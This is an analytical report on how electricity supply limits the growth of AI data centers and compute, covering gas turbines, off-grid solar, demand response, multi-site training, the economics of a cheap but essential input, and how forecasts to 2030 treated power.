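A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output. If the plant is already running, the developer doesn't have to wait for it to be built or connected to the grid. In 2024 two companies made deals involving nuclear plants in Pennsylvania. Amazon bought a data center campus next to one, with up to 960 MW to come from the plant, and Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island. That reactor had closed in 2019, and its owner planned to restart it by 2028, so Microsoft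 would wait about as long as it would for a new gas plant.

Together the two deals cover about 1.8 GW, compared with roughly 30 GW for AI data centers worldwide at the end of 2025. The approach is hard to repeat because few large plants are for sale or ready to restart. A contract with a running plant also adds no generating capacity. If Amazon takes power that used to serve other customers, someone has to replace it, and the replacement plant has to go through the queue. And if the data center is far from the plant, the contract doesn't free any room on the lines between them.

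### Gas turbines at the site

xAI installed gas turbines in Memphis instead of waiting for a larger grid connection. Their capacity was 422 MW, more than 50 times what the grid was supplying to the site. xAI planned to switch to grid power when the utility finished its upgrades and to keep the turbines as backup. Epoch AI reports that xAI moved quickly by renting equipment, running turbines before it had permits, and importing a dismantled power plant from overseas.

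Other developers have done something similar on a larger scale, using gas plants to power OpenAI's Abilene campus and Meta's Hyperion site. Enverus identified 23 projects in Texas, totaling about 12 GW, that had bypassed ERCOT's queue with their own generation. Under ERCOT's new rules, a developer that stays connected can subtract its on-site generation from the grid capacity it needs. Arshad reports that some states now require developers to bring their own power.

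The fastest option is a small turbine adapted from a jet engine, which takes 18 to 24 months from order to operation. A combined-cycle plant, which also makes electricity from its exhaust heat, takes 36 to 48 months. The small turbine can cost over 50% more to build and uses more fuel for each kilowatt-hour. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, an off-grid plant of 10 to 20 MW produces electricity at 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the cost of electricity from large combined-cycle plants approaches the price of grid power, which they put at 5.5 cents in Houston.

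Turbine supply limits how far this can go. GE Vernova planned to make 20 GW of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens planned to increase its annual output from 17 GW in 2024 to more than 30 GW in 2028. Epoch AI calculated that the two would make over 200 GW in total by 2030, about twice what it expected US AI data centers to need. But both companies sell worldwide, and in 2024 US customers accounted for only about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. GE Vernova already had orders into 2028, and only a small part of them were for data centers.

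Demand has grown since then. The US power-plant queue contained 305 GW of gas projects in June 2026, up 66% since the end of 2024. Developers will cancel some of these, but the total is larger than Epoch AI's count of the two companies' planned worldwide output through 2030. Epoch AI suggests that AI companies may be able to outbid other buyers for turbines, but until factories expand, this would mostly shift the delay to those buyers.

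### Solar panels and batteries off the grid

A developer could also skip the grid and run a data center on solar panels and batteries, perhaps with a little gas for backup. Panels and batteries are much easier to get than turbines. By mid-2025, US factories could make 55 GW of panels a year, more than the country was installing. Most of the delay in ordinary solar projects comes from permits, installation and waiting for a grid connection.

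Newkirk and colleagues assume that such a site would take 24 months. Nobody has built one at the scale of a large AI campus, so they took the figure from an earlier study and industry experts. The proposal that Epoch AI quotes also gives about two years, but it allows one to two years for land and permits and another one to two years for construction. Together, these stages would take two to four years, so a project could finish in two only if each stage took one year.

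Electricity from solar panels and batteries would be expensive. Newkirk and colleagues modeled a site with 100,000 H100s, which needs about 131 MW, and required full power in 99% of hours. In the Permian Basin, a sunny part of West Texas, the electricity cost 33 cents per kilowatt-hour with conventional alternating current. It cost 27 cents if the whole site ran on direct current, which panels and batteries produce and chips use, because the developer could leave out the inverters and buy fewer panels and batteries. These prices are about five to six times the grid price in Houston.

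The cost depends more on the longest run of cloudy days than on total sunshine, because the batteries have to last through those days. One site in Colorado and one in northern California receive almost the same sunlight over a year, but the model estimates 21 cents for the Colorado site and 61 cents for the California site, which is often foggy. Raising availability above 99% costs a lot more, and no location in the model gained enough computing time to justify going to 99.9%.

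Off-grid solar became the cheapest option in 85% of US locations once the model included the cost of the computing lost while a developer waits. That share is sensitive to lead times and falls to 55% if a gas plant takes three years instead of four. The evidence for the model's lead times is weak, because the solar figure is an assumption and the grid figure comes from the queue for power plants.

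Land is another limit. A gigawatt of panels covers about 30 square kilometers. Under Epoch AI's rule of dividing panel capacity by five, a 1 GW data center would need 5 GW of panels, covering about 150 square kilometers, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan. The Southwest has room for more than 1,000 GW of off-grid data centers, according to the proposal that Epoch AI quotes. But in December 2025 Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly by the sun.

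### Demand response

Demand response means cutting the power a site draws from the grid during the few hours when the grid is near its limit. Utilities build for those hours, so a data center that promises to draw less during them can connect with fewer new plants or lines. It might pause a training run, move chatbot traffic to another region, or switch to batteries or generators. Operators already know how to stop and restart large training runs because chips fail often.

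Researchers at Duke University estimated that US grids could serve another 76 GW of demand if the new users cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours. The researchers expected partial cuts spread over about 85 hours, so the average cut would be about a quarter of the load. With cuts of 1%, the estimate rises to 126 GW. Either cut would reduce computing only slightly. Epoch AI thinks a developer that combines demand response with its own solar power could shorten a wait of five to seven years to about two.

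So far, companies have used demand response at a far smaller scale. Google has agreed to it in Indiana and Tennessee, EPRI is running a demonstration project, and the startup Emerald AI is developing it with Oracle and Nvidia. Epoch AI cautions that nobody knows how well demand response would work at close to 100 GW. The 76 GW is a national total, so a developer can't tell from it whether the lines to its own site have spare capacity.

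ERCOT is preparing a service that will let a large user connect before the utility finishes its upgrades, provided ERCOT can automatically reduce the user's draw whenever nearby lines fill up. Texas approved the service in June 2026, but ERCOT needs 8 to 12 months to change its systems before offering it, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). SPP, a grid operator in the central United States, has FERC approval for another service that doesn't guarantee power, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. A developer that accepts such terms gets some power sooner but may wait years for an uninterrupted supply.

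PJM has found it harder to agree on rules. It proposed letting data centers avoid certain charges by volunteering to be cut off first in an emergency, with compulsory cuts if too few volunteered. Data centers objected that existing customers had no such obligation. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut off large users that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

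Cuts also have to be coordinated. On July 22, 2026, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators at the same moment after a routine disturbance on the lines. PJM (2026) called it the largest such event in its history and said it affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. The data centers switched to protect their equipment, not as part of demand response, but the event shows that they can stop using grid power very quickly. It also shows that a sudden drop of several gigawatts can endanger the grid, so an operator would need to control the timing of cuts.

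### Training at several sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can divide a training run among several sites. Each site keeps a copy of the model and trains it on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. Google trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data center in 2023, though that run needed only about 35 MW.

Long-distance connections limit how well this works. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each site would have to send about 405 billion numbers every time the sites combined their changes. At two bytes per number, this is 810 gigabytes, which would take about two-thirds of a second to send at 10 terabits per second. A link a tenth as fast would take more than six seconds, and the chips might sit idle for part of that time. Sites can save time by combining changes less often, but their copies of the model then diverge in between, which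 can make training less effective.

A training run split across several sites needs as much total power as one at a single site. A run at the low end of EPRI's 2030 projection of 4 to 16 GW would still need four 1 GW campuses, each with its own grid connection or power plant. But four such sites are easier to find than one with 4 GW, and the developer can begin using each as soon as it is ready. OpenAI and Oracle found several gigawatt-scale sites within about a year. Developers also use most of their compute for work other than the final training run, and they can place much of their research and inference at smaller sites wherever power is available.

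## Why a cheap input can still hold back compute

Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute, which gave forecasters such as AI Impacts a reason to leave it out. As a defense of a whole forecast, the argument has three steps:

1. Electricity costs little compared with chips.
2. Developers will therefore pay whatever it takes to get it.
3. Supply will therefore grow to meet their demand.

If all of this is true, forecasts based on spending and the price of computation need only a small correction for electricity. There is good evidence that power is cheap next to chips and that developers will pay heavily to get it sooner. It is much less clear that supply will grow quickly in response, because offering more for a turbine doesn't always get it delivered earlier.

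### What electricity costs next to chips

Epoch AI estimates that a typical data center with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the servers and buildings spread over their working lives. It assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its full power on average, that the whole site uses 1.14 times as much electricity as the equipment (a PUE of 1.14), and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site would then use about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $0.59 billion, or 7% of the annual total.

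Electricity's share of the site's cost depends heavily on how long the servers last. With a three-year life, the site costs about $13 billion a year and electricity is under 5% of that. With a seven-year life, the total falls to $7 billion and electricity is a little over 8%.

Power plants are also a small part of the cost of building a data center. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay the Dwarkesh Podcast's host wrote with a researcher at the AI Futures Project, puts power generation at about 7% of the cost and chips at 60 to 70%.

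If the price of electricity tripled, the total cost of Epoch AI's site would rise by about $1.2 billion a year, or 14%. A developer that already expects to earn more than $8.5 billion from the site would probably still build it.

### When cost share is a good guide

Economists have a formal version of the idea that a cheap input matters little. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, applies to an economy that uses its resources efficiently. It gives the effect on total output when one industry becomes slightly more or less productive:

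change in output ≈ industry's sales as a share of GDP × change in its productivity

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives the example of a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending. If its productivity falls by 10%, output falls by 2%.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer that divides a fixed budget between chips and power. If power is 10% of the budget and each dollar spent on power buys 10% less, compute falls by about 1%. The loss is small because the developer can buy slightly fewer chips and spend the savings on power.

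Hulten's theorem describes the outcome after everyone has finished adjusting, and it is an approximation that gets worse as the change gets larger. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares electricity production with Walmart. Each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the theorem implies that losing the same fraction of productivity in either would do the same damage. Baqaee and Farhi show that a large loss would do much more damage in electricity.

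The difference comes from how easily buyers can replace one input with another. When replacement is hard, a scarce input takes up a growing share of their spending, so its original share understates the damage from a shortage. When Baqaee and Farhi allowed for this effect, their estimate of the world output lost to the oil shocks of the 1970s rose from 0.23% to 0.61%. They also cite studies finding that industries can do little, and sometimes almost nothing, to replace one input with another over a business cycle.

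Chips and power are close to an extreme case, since a chip without power computes nothing and extra power can't replace a missing chip. Suppose a developer splits a $10 billion budget into $9 billion for chips and $1 billion for power, and each chip needs a fixed amount of power. The table compares two kinds of shortage. In the first, each dollar buys less power, but the developer can still buy as much as it wants and can rebalance its budget. In the second, the developer has already bought the chips and can't buy more power at any price.

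| Reduction in power per dollar, or in power available | Loss of compute predicted from cost share | Actual loss if power is dearer but still for sale | Actual loss if no more power is for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% | 90% |

If a dollar buys half as much power, for example, the original amount of computing costs $9 billion for chips and $2 billion for power. The developer's $10 billion then buys 9% less computing. If a dollar buys only a tenth as much power, the original amount costs $19 billion, more than half of it for power.

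Fixed proportions alone therefore barely affect the accuracy of the prediction when the price of power changes only slightly. The prediction fails when power becomes many times more expensive, and it fails worst when the amount of power available can't increase for a while.

Real developers have somewhat more flexibility than this example allows. They can get more computing from the same power by choosing more efficient chips. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt of Google's Ironwood chips would deliver about twice as many FLOP/s as the gigawatt of Nvidia chips planned for OpenAI's Abilene site. Although no power source can replace a chip, different sources can also replace one another fairly well.

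The longer the forecast period, the more a forecaster can assume that electricity supply will adjust. Over 20 years, power companies have time to build plants and lines, so a forecaster can reasonably treat electricity as a cost rather than a limit. Davidson's median takeoff, however, lasted about three years. Newkirk and colleagues estimate a four-year lead time for gas plants, so a plant ordered on the first day of such a takeoff would open about a year after it ended.

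### The cost of six idle months

Suppose a developer has filled a 1 GW site with chips, but the power arrives six months late. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* puts the Nvidia servers for such a site at about $20 billion and their useful life at about five years. The servers therefore lose about $4 billion of value a year, so six idle months cost the developer about $2 billion.

At full load, the site would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $0.76 billion at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The delay therefore costs as much as two and a half years of electricity.

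The price of 8.7 cents is close to what US industrial customers have been paying. The monthly figures in Protein Report's *Monthly U.S. industrial electricity price* average 8.6 cents for 2025 and 8.8 cents for the year to March 2026. Prices have risen since. The US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) reports 9.64 cents for industrial customers and 14.47 cents for commercial ones in August 2026. At those prices, the year's electricity would cost $0.84 billion and $1.27 billion, respectively. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* assumes 15 cents and gets about $1.3 billion.

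Estimates of the delay's cost vary more, mainly because analysts disagree about how much hardware to count and how quickly it loses value. Epoch AI estimates that all the computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, compared with $20 billion for Nvidia servers alone. Dwarkesh Podcast assumes that developers have to replace chips every three years.

| Hardware | Useful life | Cost of six idle months |
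|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 7 years | $1.4 billion |
| $20 billion | 5 years | $2.0 billion |
| $20 billion | 3 years | $3.3 billion |
| $30 billion | 5 years | $3.0 billion |
| $30 billion | 3 years | $5.0 billion |

Even with the lowest figure in the table and electricity at 15 cents, six idle months cost more than a full year of electricity.

These figures assume that the developer already has the chips and can't use them anywhere else. A developer that foresees the delay can order the chips later and lose only the profit that the site would have made. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that a company renting out AI computers earns $10 to 12 billion in revenue per gigawatt a year. After subtracting Epoch AI's $8.5 billion of yearly costs, six months of lost profit would be about $0.8 to 1.8 billion. This is a rough estimate, since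 the two sources may measure a gigawatt differently.

Compute has sold for much more than that when scarce. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, reports prices of up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year for large amounts of compute available soon. At that price, delaying one gigawatt by six months would lose $25 billion in revenue. SemiAnalysis also estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic can earn over $100 billion per gigawatt a year by selling the output of their models. That figure is less useful for valuing an average gigawatt, because it applies only if they have enough customers to use the extra capacity.

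A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide how much extra to pay for power that comes sooner. At Newkirk and colleagues' price of 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, off-grid solar in West Texas would cost a 1 GW site $1.6 billion a year more than electricity at 8.7 cents. Over the servers' five-year life, that adds up to $8 billion. Two years of delay would cost the same amount, so the solar power breaks even if it arrives two years sooner.

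### Adding lost compute to the price of power

Newkirk and colleagues included this trade-off in a comparison of power sources across the continental United States. They divided the country into 4,317 hexagons and simulated a site with 100,000 H100s at the center of each. They calculated how much power the chips and their cooling would need in every hour of a typical year, then searched for the cheapest design that could supply it for each of three options: solar panels with batteries, gas turbines with diesel backup, and a grid connection.

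Energy analysts usually compare such options by levelized cost, which is the total cost of building and running a system divided by the electricity it delivers. Newkirk and colleagues added the value of the computing that a developer loses before the site opens:

speed-adjusted cost = (construction cost + operating cost + value of lost compute) ÷ electricity delivered

The analysis discounts both costs and electricity by 7% a year, so later amounts count for less. It values lost compute by multiplying the number of chips by the hours of waiting and by $2.40, the market price for renting an H100 for an hour in May 2025.

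For 100,000 chips, each year of delay in opening the site costs $2.1 billion. The site would draw roughly 100 MW on average, so paying 27 cents per kilowatt-hour for solar power instead of 5.5 cents for Houston grid power would cost about $190 million more a year. Opening one year earlier would cover about 11 years of that premium, before discounting.

A grid connection was usually the cheapest option by ordinary levelized cost, but when cost was adjusted for speed, off-grid solar was cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in nearly all the rest. By the speed-adjusted measure, the grid was cheapest where power was cheap and the wait was fairly short, as in East Texas and Georgia, which had industrial prices below 6 cents and a three-year wait. It was also cheapest in Maine, which has weak sunshine and the shortest wait in the country.

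If gas plants opened in three years, the share of locations where solar was cheapest fell to 55%, with gas cheapest in 35% and the grid in 9%. The second-cheapest source was within one cent per kilowatt-hour of the cheapest in only 3.5% of locations in the main case and 8.1% with faster gas.

The results are much more sensitive to the value of a chip-hour than to the cost of equipment. Newkirk and colleagues calculated how much an hour on one H100 would have to be worth for solar and the grid to be equally good choices for a developer. The median was $1.61, but it ranged from under $1 in the sunniest regions to over $4 in the cloudiest. They consider $2.40 a cautious estimate of an hour's value, since a developer that can't earn that much per hour from a chip could rent it out.

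But the rental price also has to cover the chip. Newkirk and colleagues say their method doesn't assume that a developer buys chips and leaves them idle. A developer that buys its chips later also pays for them later, so it doesn't lose the full $2.40. If profit is 15 to 29% of revenue, as the estimates above imply, it loses about $0.36 to $0.70 an hour. This is well below the $1.61 median, so the grid would beat solar in at least half of the country. At the scarcity prices SemiAnalysis reports, though, which are more than four times the earlier revenue estimate, solar's advantage would be larger than Newkirk and colleagues found.

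They also leave out the cost of any new lines and transformers the site requires, which favors the grid. In solar's favor, they assume that a developer has no trouble getting land and can buy direct-current equipment that manufacturers don't yet make at scale. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence that developers should choose solar, but better evidence that they can afford to pay several times the grid price for electricity when chips would otherwise sit unused.

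### Whether money can speed up supply

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that power shortages would add "months — but not years" to data center construction. It started from the low price of power, about a tenth of the cost of chips at the largest AI data centers, and argued that if developers lose billions of dollars by waiting, they have both the money and the motive to get around a shortage.

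Epoch AI also suggests that total US power supply was flat for decades because demand stopped growing. It disputes the common view that the country has forgotten how to build power plants, since electricity prices were also flat after inflation and a shortage of plants should have raised them. It suggests that the industry has had only about three years to react to AI. Adding 100 GW by 2030 would take growth of 2 to 3% a year, which the country last managed around the 1980s.

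AI developers can also outbid other buyers for equipment. If the price of a turbine doubled, a factory or a utility might cancel its plans, but an AI developer's total costs would barely rise. A utility in another country may then have to wait for its turbine, but that delay doesn't change a forecast of AI compute.

Spending on turbines is small compared with spending on chips. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, the three largest turbine makers expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from around 100 GW of turbines. If AI developers paid $200 billion instead, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of investment across all the makers' businesses at the current rate. Developers would pay an extra $1 billion per gigawatt. If the servers for each gigawatt cost $20 billion and lose their value over five years, a developer would recover the extra $1 billion by getting power three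 months sooner.

Some suppliers have already responded. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid rise in new companies selling gas equipment for use at data centers. It forecasts that by 2028, more than half of the data centers built each year will have their own power. SemiAnalysis calculates that a developer like Anthropic could earn back the price of a power plant in 20 days of selling access to its models, and calls paying twice as much for faster power "a no-brainer."

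AI developers can get only a limited number of extra turbines by outbidding other customers. Epoch AI reports that AI accounted for about 65% of Siemens's most recent turbine orders. If AI developers bought out every other customer behind those orders, they would get only about 1.5 times as many turbines. They had more room to outbid others at GE Vernova, where data centers made up a small part of the backlog. Once AI developers have outbid all other customers, their supply can grow only as fast as total turbine production.

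Equipment makers have good reason to expand slowly. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that at ordinary profit margins, a new factory for turbines, transformers or copper wire pays off only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. In the early 2000s, turbine makers including GE and Siemens expected electricity demand to rise sharply and greatly expanded their factories. Demand then collapsed, and the unused capacity nearly bankrupted some of them. Managers who remember this will want more than a few years of strong sales from AI before building another factory.

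AI developers rarely commit for that long. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* describes compute contracts that last about five years, and points out that a $300 billion deal for 5 GW might begin with 2 GW, with the rest depending on the AI company's growth. A turbine maker that builds a factory to serve the full 5 GW could lose its customers long before paying off the factory. Developers could remove this risk by paying in advance or guaranteeing orders, and the arithmetic above suggests they could afford to. But Epoch AI found developers' spending on power up to December 2025 "fairly conservative," perhaps because they were unsure how much they would need.

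Developers can also cause shortages by underestimating their growth. In an example from Dwarkesh Podcast, cloud companies plan for investment to grow by 30% a year until 2030 but end up wanting 40%, which leaves them about 20 GW short in 2030. Since a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, they would have to notice the error by 2028, or earlier if they needed new gas plants. Labor could be scarce too. The Abilene project employed more than 5,000 people to build 1.2 GW. At the same ratio, building 100 GW at once would take about 417,000 workers, compared with a total of 800,000 electricians in the United States.

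Epoch AI's estimate of months is most plausible while developers can still find spare grid capacity, rent turbines and outbid other customers. Newkirk and colleagues expect continued construction to use up the spare capacity and rental turbines eventually, after which growth would depend more on new factories. An energy-storage expert told them that existing suppliers could deliver a large order of battery cathodes in about 12 months, but that starting production somewhere new would take 18 to 36 months. If new turbine and transformer factories take about as long, a shortage could last two or three years even after developers agree to pay for them.

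## How much power limits changed the projections

Electricity became a regular part of AI forecasts in 2024. Analyses from March, June and August of that year all named power as a serious limit on new data centers. But a power limit lowers a forecast only if it holds compute below what developers would otherwise use, and in most projections to 2030 it did not.

### The first forecasts to run into power

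In March 2024, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis argued in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* that AI companies were shorter of data centers than of chips. They used forecasts of chip shipments to estimate how much power AI chips would need, then compared it with the capacity of more than 3,500 data centers in North America. They expected computing equipment in the world's data centers to need 96 GW in 2026, up from 49 GW in 2023, with AI accounting for about 40 GW of the 2026 total. An International Energy Agency forecast for 2026 implied only about 10 GW for AI, a level they expected AI to pass by early 2025. The 96 GW was what the chips would need if data centers could house them all, and they warned of a "real power crunch" before demand reached that level.

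In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extended the projection to the end of the decade. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his essay on the future of AI, projects that the largest training cluster will grow tenfold every two years.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 MW | About $500 million |
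| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Billions of dollars |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | Tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | Over $1 trillion |

The 2030 cluster would use more than 20% of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner wrote that power was already the binding constraint on the 1 GW and 10 GW clusters, since a buyer might wait a year for chips but much longer for power, land and permits. He thought chips were probably a smaller problem.

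Even so, Aschenbrenner did not lower his projection, because he thought natural gas could supply the power. He estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year, and about $100 billion of power plants. He allowed about two years to build a combined-cycle plant, half the lead time that Newkirk and colleagues later estimated. If regulation and climate pledges blocked gas in the United States, he expected developers to build in the Middle East, which would move the compute abroad without reducing it.

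Aschenbrenner's 100 GW is about 17 times the 6 GW that Epoch AI calculated for the largest training run of the same year. Most of the gap comes from the number of chips. Epoch AI's run would need about 13 million H100-equivalents for seven months, while Aschenbrenner's cluster has 100 million, partly because he wanted room for experiments and failed runs. The rest comes from efficiency. Aschenbrenner allowed 1 kW for each H100-equivalent throughout the decade, while Epoch AI's assumptions imply about 0.43 kW by 2030.

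### Four ceilings for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be in 2030. It estimated separate limits for power, chips, training data and latency, and took the lowest as the limit on the run. Latency is the unavoidable delay in each step of training. It limits how many batches of data fit into a run, because a model has to finish one batch before it starts the next.

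The calculation for power has four steps:

1. US data centers of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. If this grows by 15% a year, it reaches about 90 GW in 2030.
2. Data centers that do other work grow by 8% a year, from 37 GW to about 60 GW. This leaves 30 GW for AI, ten times what it had at the end of 2023.
3. The company with the most AI capacity has 33% of the total and can put 80% of its share into one run, so a single run can get about 26%.
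4. 26% of 30 GW is about 8 GW.

The 33% is Google's estimated share of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024. The 80% comes from Epoch AI's rough assumption that a developer uses about as much compute to run a model as to train it. If training compute grows fourfold a year, running last year's models takes a quarter as much compute as training this year's, which leaves 80% of the total for training.

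These two percentages describe how much a developer could concentrate its resources, but developers have concentrated them far less. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. If the leading company put 40% of its capacity into the run instead of 80%, the run would get 4 GW, less than the 6 GW that the trend requires.

The result depends even more on the first step, because the power left for AI is the difference between two large numbers. If total growth were 10% a year instead of 15%, AI would have about 11 GW in 2030 and the largest training run would have less than 3 GW. At 20%, AI would have about 59 GW and the largest run about 15 GW. Epoch AI thought growth of 10 to 30% a year was achievable.

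Epoch AI chose 15% after looking at forecasts by utilities, Goldman Sachs and others. Those forecasts predicted how much power data centers would use, which may be well below what suppliers could provide if developers paid for it. Epoch AI acknowledged this and called its estimate conservative. It calculated that paying for new gas plants would add only about 20% to the cost of the chips they powered, or 40% by 2030, but it did not count on such plants because connecting them to the grid is slow.

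Epoch AI gave each input a low, middle and high value and ran a simulation, which estimated an 80% chance that the power available for one training run would be between 2 and 45 GW. The simulation appears to contain an error that makes this range too wide. Epoch AI reasoned that developers short of power would train for longer, making up for some of the shortage, but its published settings instead link longer runs with faster growth in power.

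| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with the trend of 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1–5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 0.05 to 1.5 times |
| Power at several sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1 to 10 times |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5 to 25 times |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3 to 1,000 times |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 15 to 500 times |

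A developer can train at one campus or at several sites, so the simulation uses whichever allows the larger run. Epoch AI expected the links between sites to be fast enough for runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The ceiling for chips depends on two specialized manufacturing steps, making high-bandwidth memory and joining it to the processor (advanced packaging). Epoch AI's middle estimate was that one developer could train on 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The ceiling for data is the least certain because nobody knows how much a model can learn from video, images or text written by other models.

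### Why the central projection stayed the same

Epoch AI considered a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030. The existing trend of 4.1-fold growth a year, extended six years from Llama 3.1 405B, gives 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A forecast that ignored electricity would therefore have projected about the same amount of compute.

The study added a ranking of the limits, in which power would probably be the first reached and chips the second. Without the power limit, its middle estimate of what was feasible would have been about 4.5 times as high, rising to the 9 × 10²⁹ that chips allow. But developers following the historical trend would not have needed that much by 2030, so removing the power limit would not have changed the size of the expected run.

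But the margin was thin. The trend required about 6 GW and the estimated supply was about 8 GW, a surplus that fourfold yearly growth would use up within a few months. If the same growth rates continue through 2031, AI's share of data center capacity rises by about 30% that year and chips become 28% more efficient. Together these raise the amount of compute that power allows about 1.7-fold, or twofold if training runs also keep getting longer, while the trend requires four times as much compute. The middle estimates therefore imply that power would start to lower the projection almost as soon as the study's forecast period ended. Because the supply estimates ranged from 2 to 45 GW, this could also start several years earlier or later.

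### Turning lost compute into lost time

Saying that a shortage cuts compute by half tells a forecaster little about when AI will reach some level of ability. For that, the cut has to become a delay. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, then

delay in years = ln(cut) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the cut is the factor by which compute falls short, such as 2 if developers have half of what they would otherwise have. At fourfold growth, halving compute costs ln 2 ÷ ln 4, or half a year. After six more months of growth, developers have as much as they would have had without the shortage.

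| Compute available | Delay at 4-fold growth a year | At 3-fold growth | At 2.25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the projection | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months |
| Half | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| A quarter | 12 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| A tenth | 20 months | 25 months | 34 months |

When compute is growing fast, even a large error in estimating it puts a forecast's dates off by a fairly short time. If compute is quadrupling annually, a forecaster who ignores power and overestimates compute by a factor of ten is off by less than two years.

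The formula should use the growth rate of compute, even when the shortage is of electricity. Suppose a developer always has half the power it planned for, and its power supply grows 2.2-fold a year. It reaches the power planned for any given date more than ten months late. But it reaches the planned compute only six months late, because chips become more efficient in the meantime.

The formula applies to a shortage that reduces compute by the same proportion every year. A shortage that slows growth delays milestones more the longer it lasts. A 1,000-fold increase in compute takes 5.0 years at fourfold annual growth and 6.3 years at threefold growth. At the 2.6-fold growth METR forecasts, it would take 7.2 years if that rate continued. If a shortage ends and developers then install the chips they had been storing, compute returns to its old path and later milestones need not be delayed.

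### What later projections did with power

Some forecasters still calculated power only after they had settled how much compute there would be. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provided the compute projections for *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Dean derived this rate from the supply of chips, expecting them to become 1.35 times as efficient each year while production grew 1.65-fold. As in Epoch AI's study, memory and packaging limited production.

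Dean then multiplied the number of chips by the power each would need. The total rose from 9 GW in 2024 to about 60 GW at the end of 2027, including 50 GW in the United States and 10 GW for the leading AI company. Dean noted that 50 GW would be about 3.5% of US generating capacity, but the forecast never reduces the number of chips in use to account for a power shortage.

Epoch AI expects US AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, which gives a rough idea of what such a step might have done. If that were all the power available, the United States could run 33 to 50 million H100-equivalents at Dean's efficiency, instead of about 83 million. At 2.25-fold growth a year, this is a delay of 8 to 14 months. The effect of power alone could be smaller, because Epoch AI's figure may be lower for other reasons, such as slower spending on chips.

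The leading company's compute grows faster in Dean's forecast, at 3.4-fold a year, so the same proportional cut would set it back 5 to 9 months. That is a long delay in a scenario that goes from superhuman programming to superintelligence within 2027. By then, little of the company's compute goes to training new models. Experiments use 35% of it, up from 4% in 2024, because Dean expects AI researchers to be plentiful and compute for their experiments to be scarce. A power shortage would therefore slow the scenario mainly by limiting how many ideas those researchers could test.

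Extrapolating chip supply to 2030 gives much larger numbers. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, cites RAND research projecting that AI data centers worldwide may need 68 GW in 2027 and up to 327 GW in 2030. The 2030 figure is about two-thirds of average US generation and more than three times the 100 GW that EPRI derived from fast-growing investment. It is an estimate of the electricity the chips would need and doesn't account for whether that much could be supplied. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's work but also uses announced data center projects, which indirectly reflect power limits because companies usually announce sites where they think they can get electricity.

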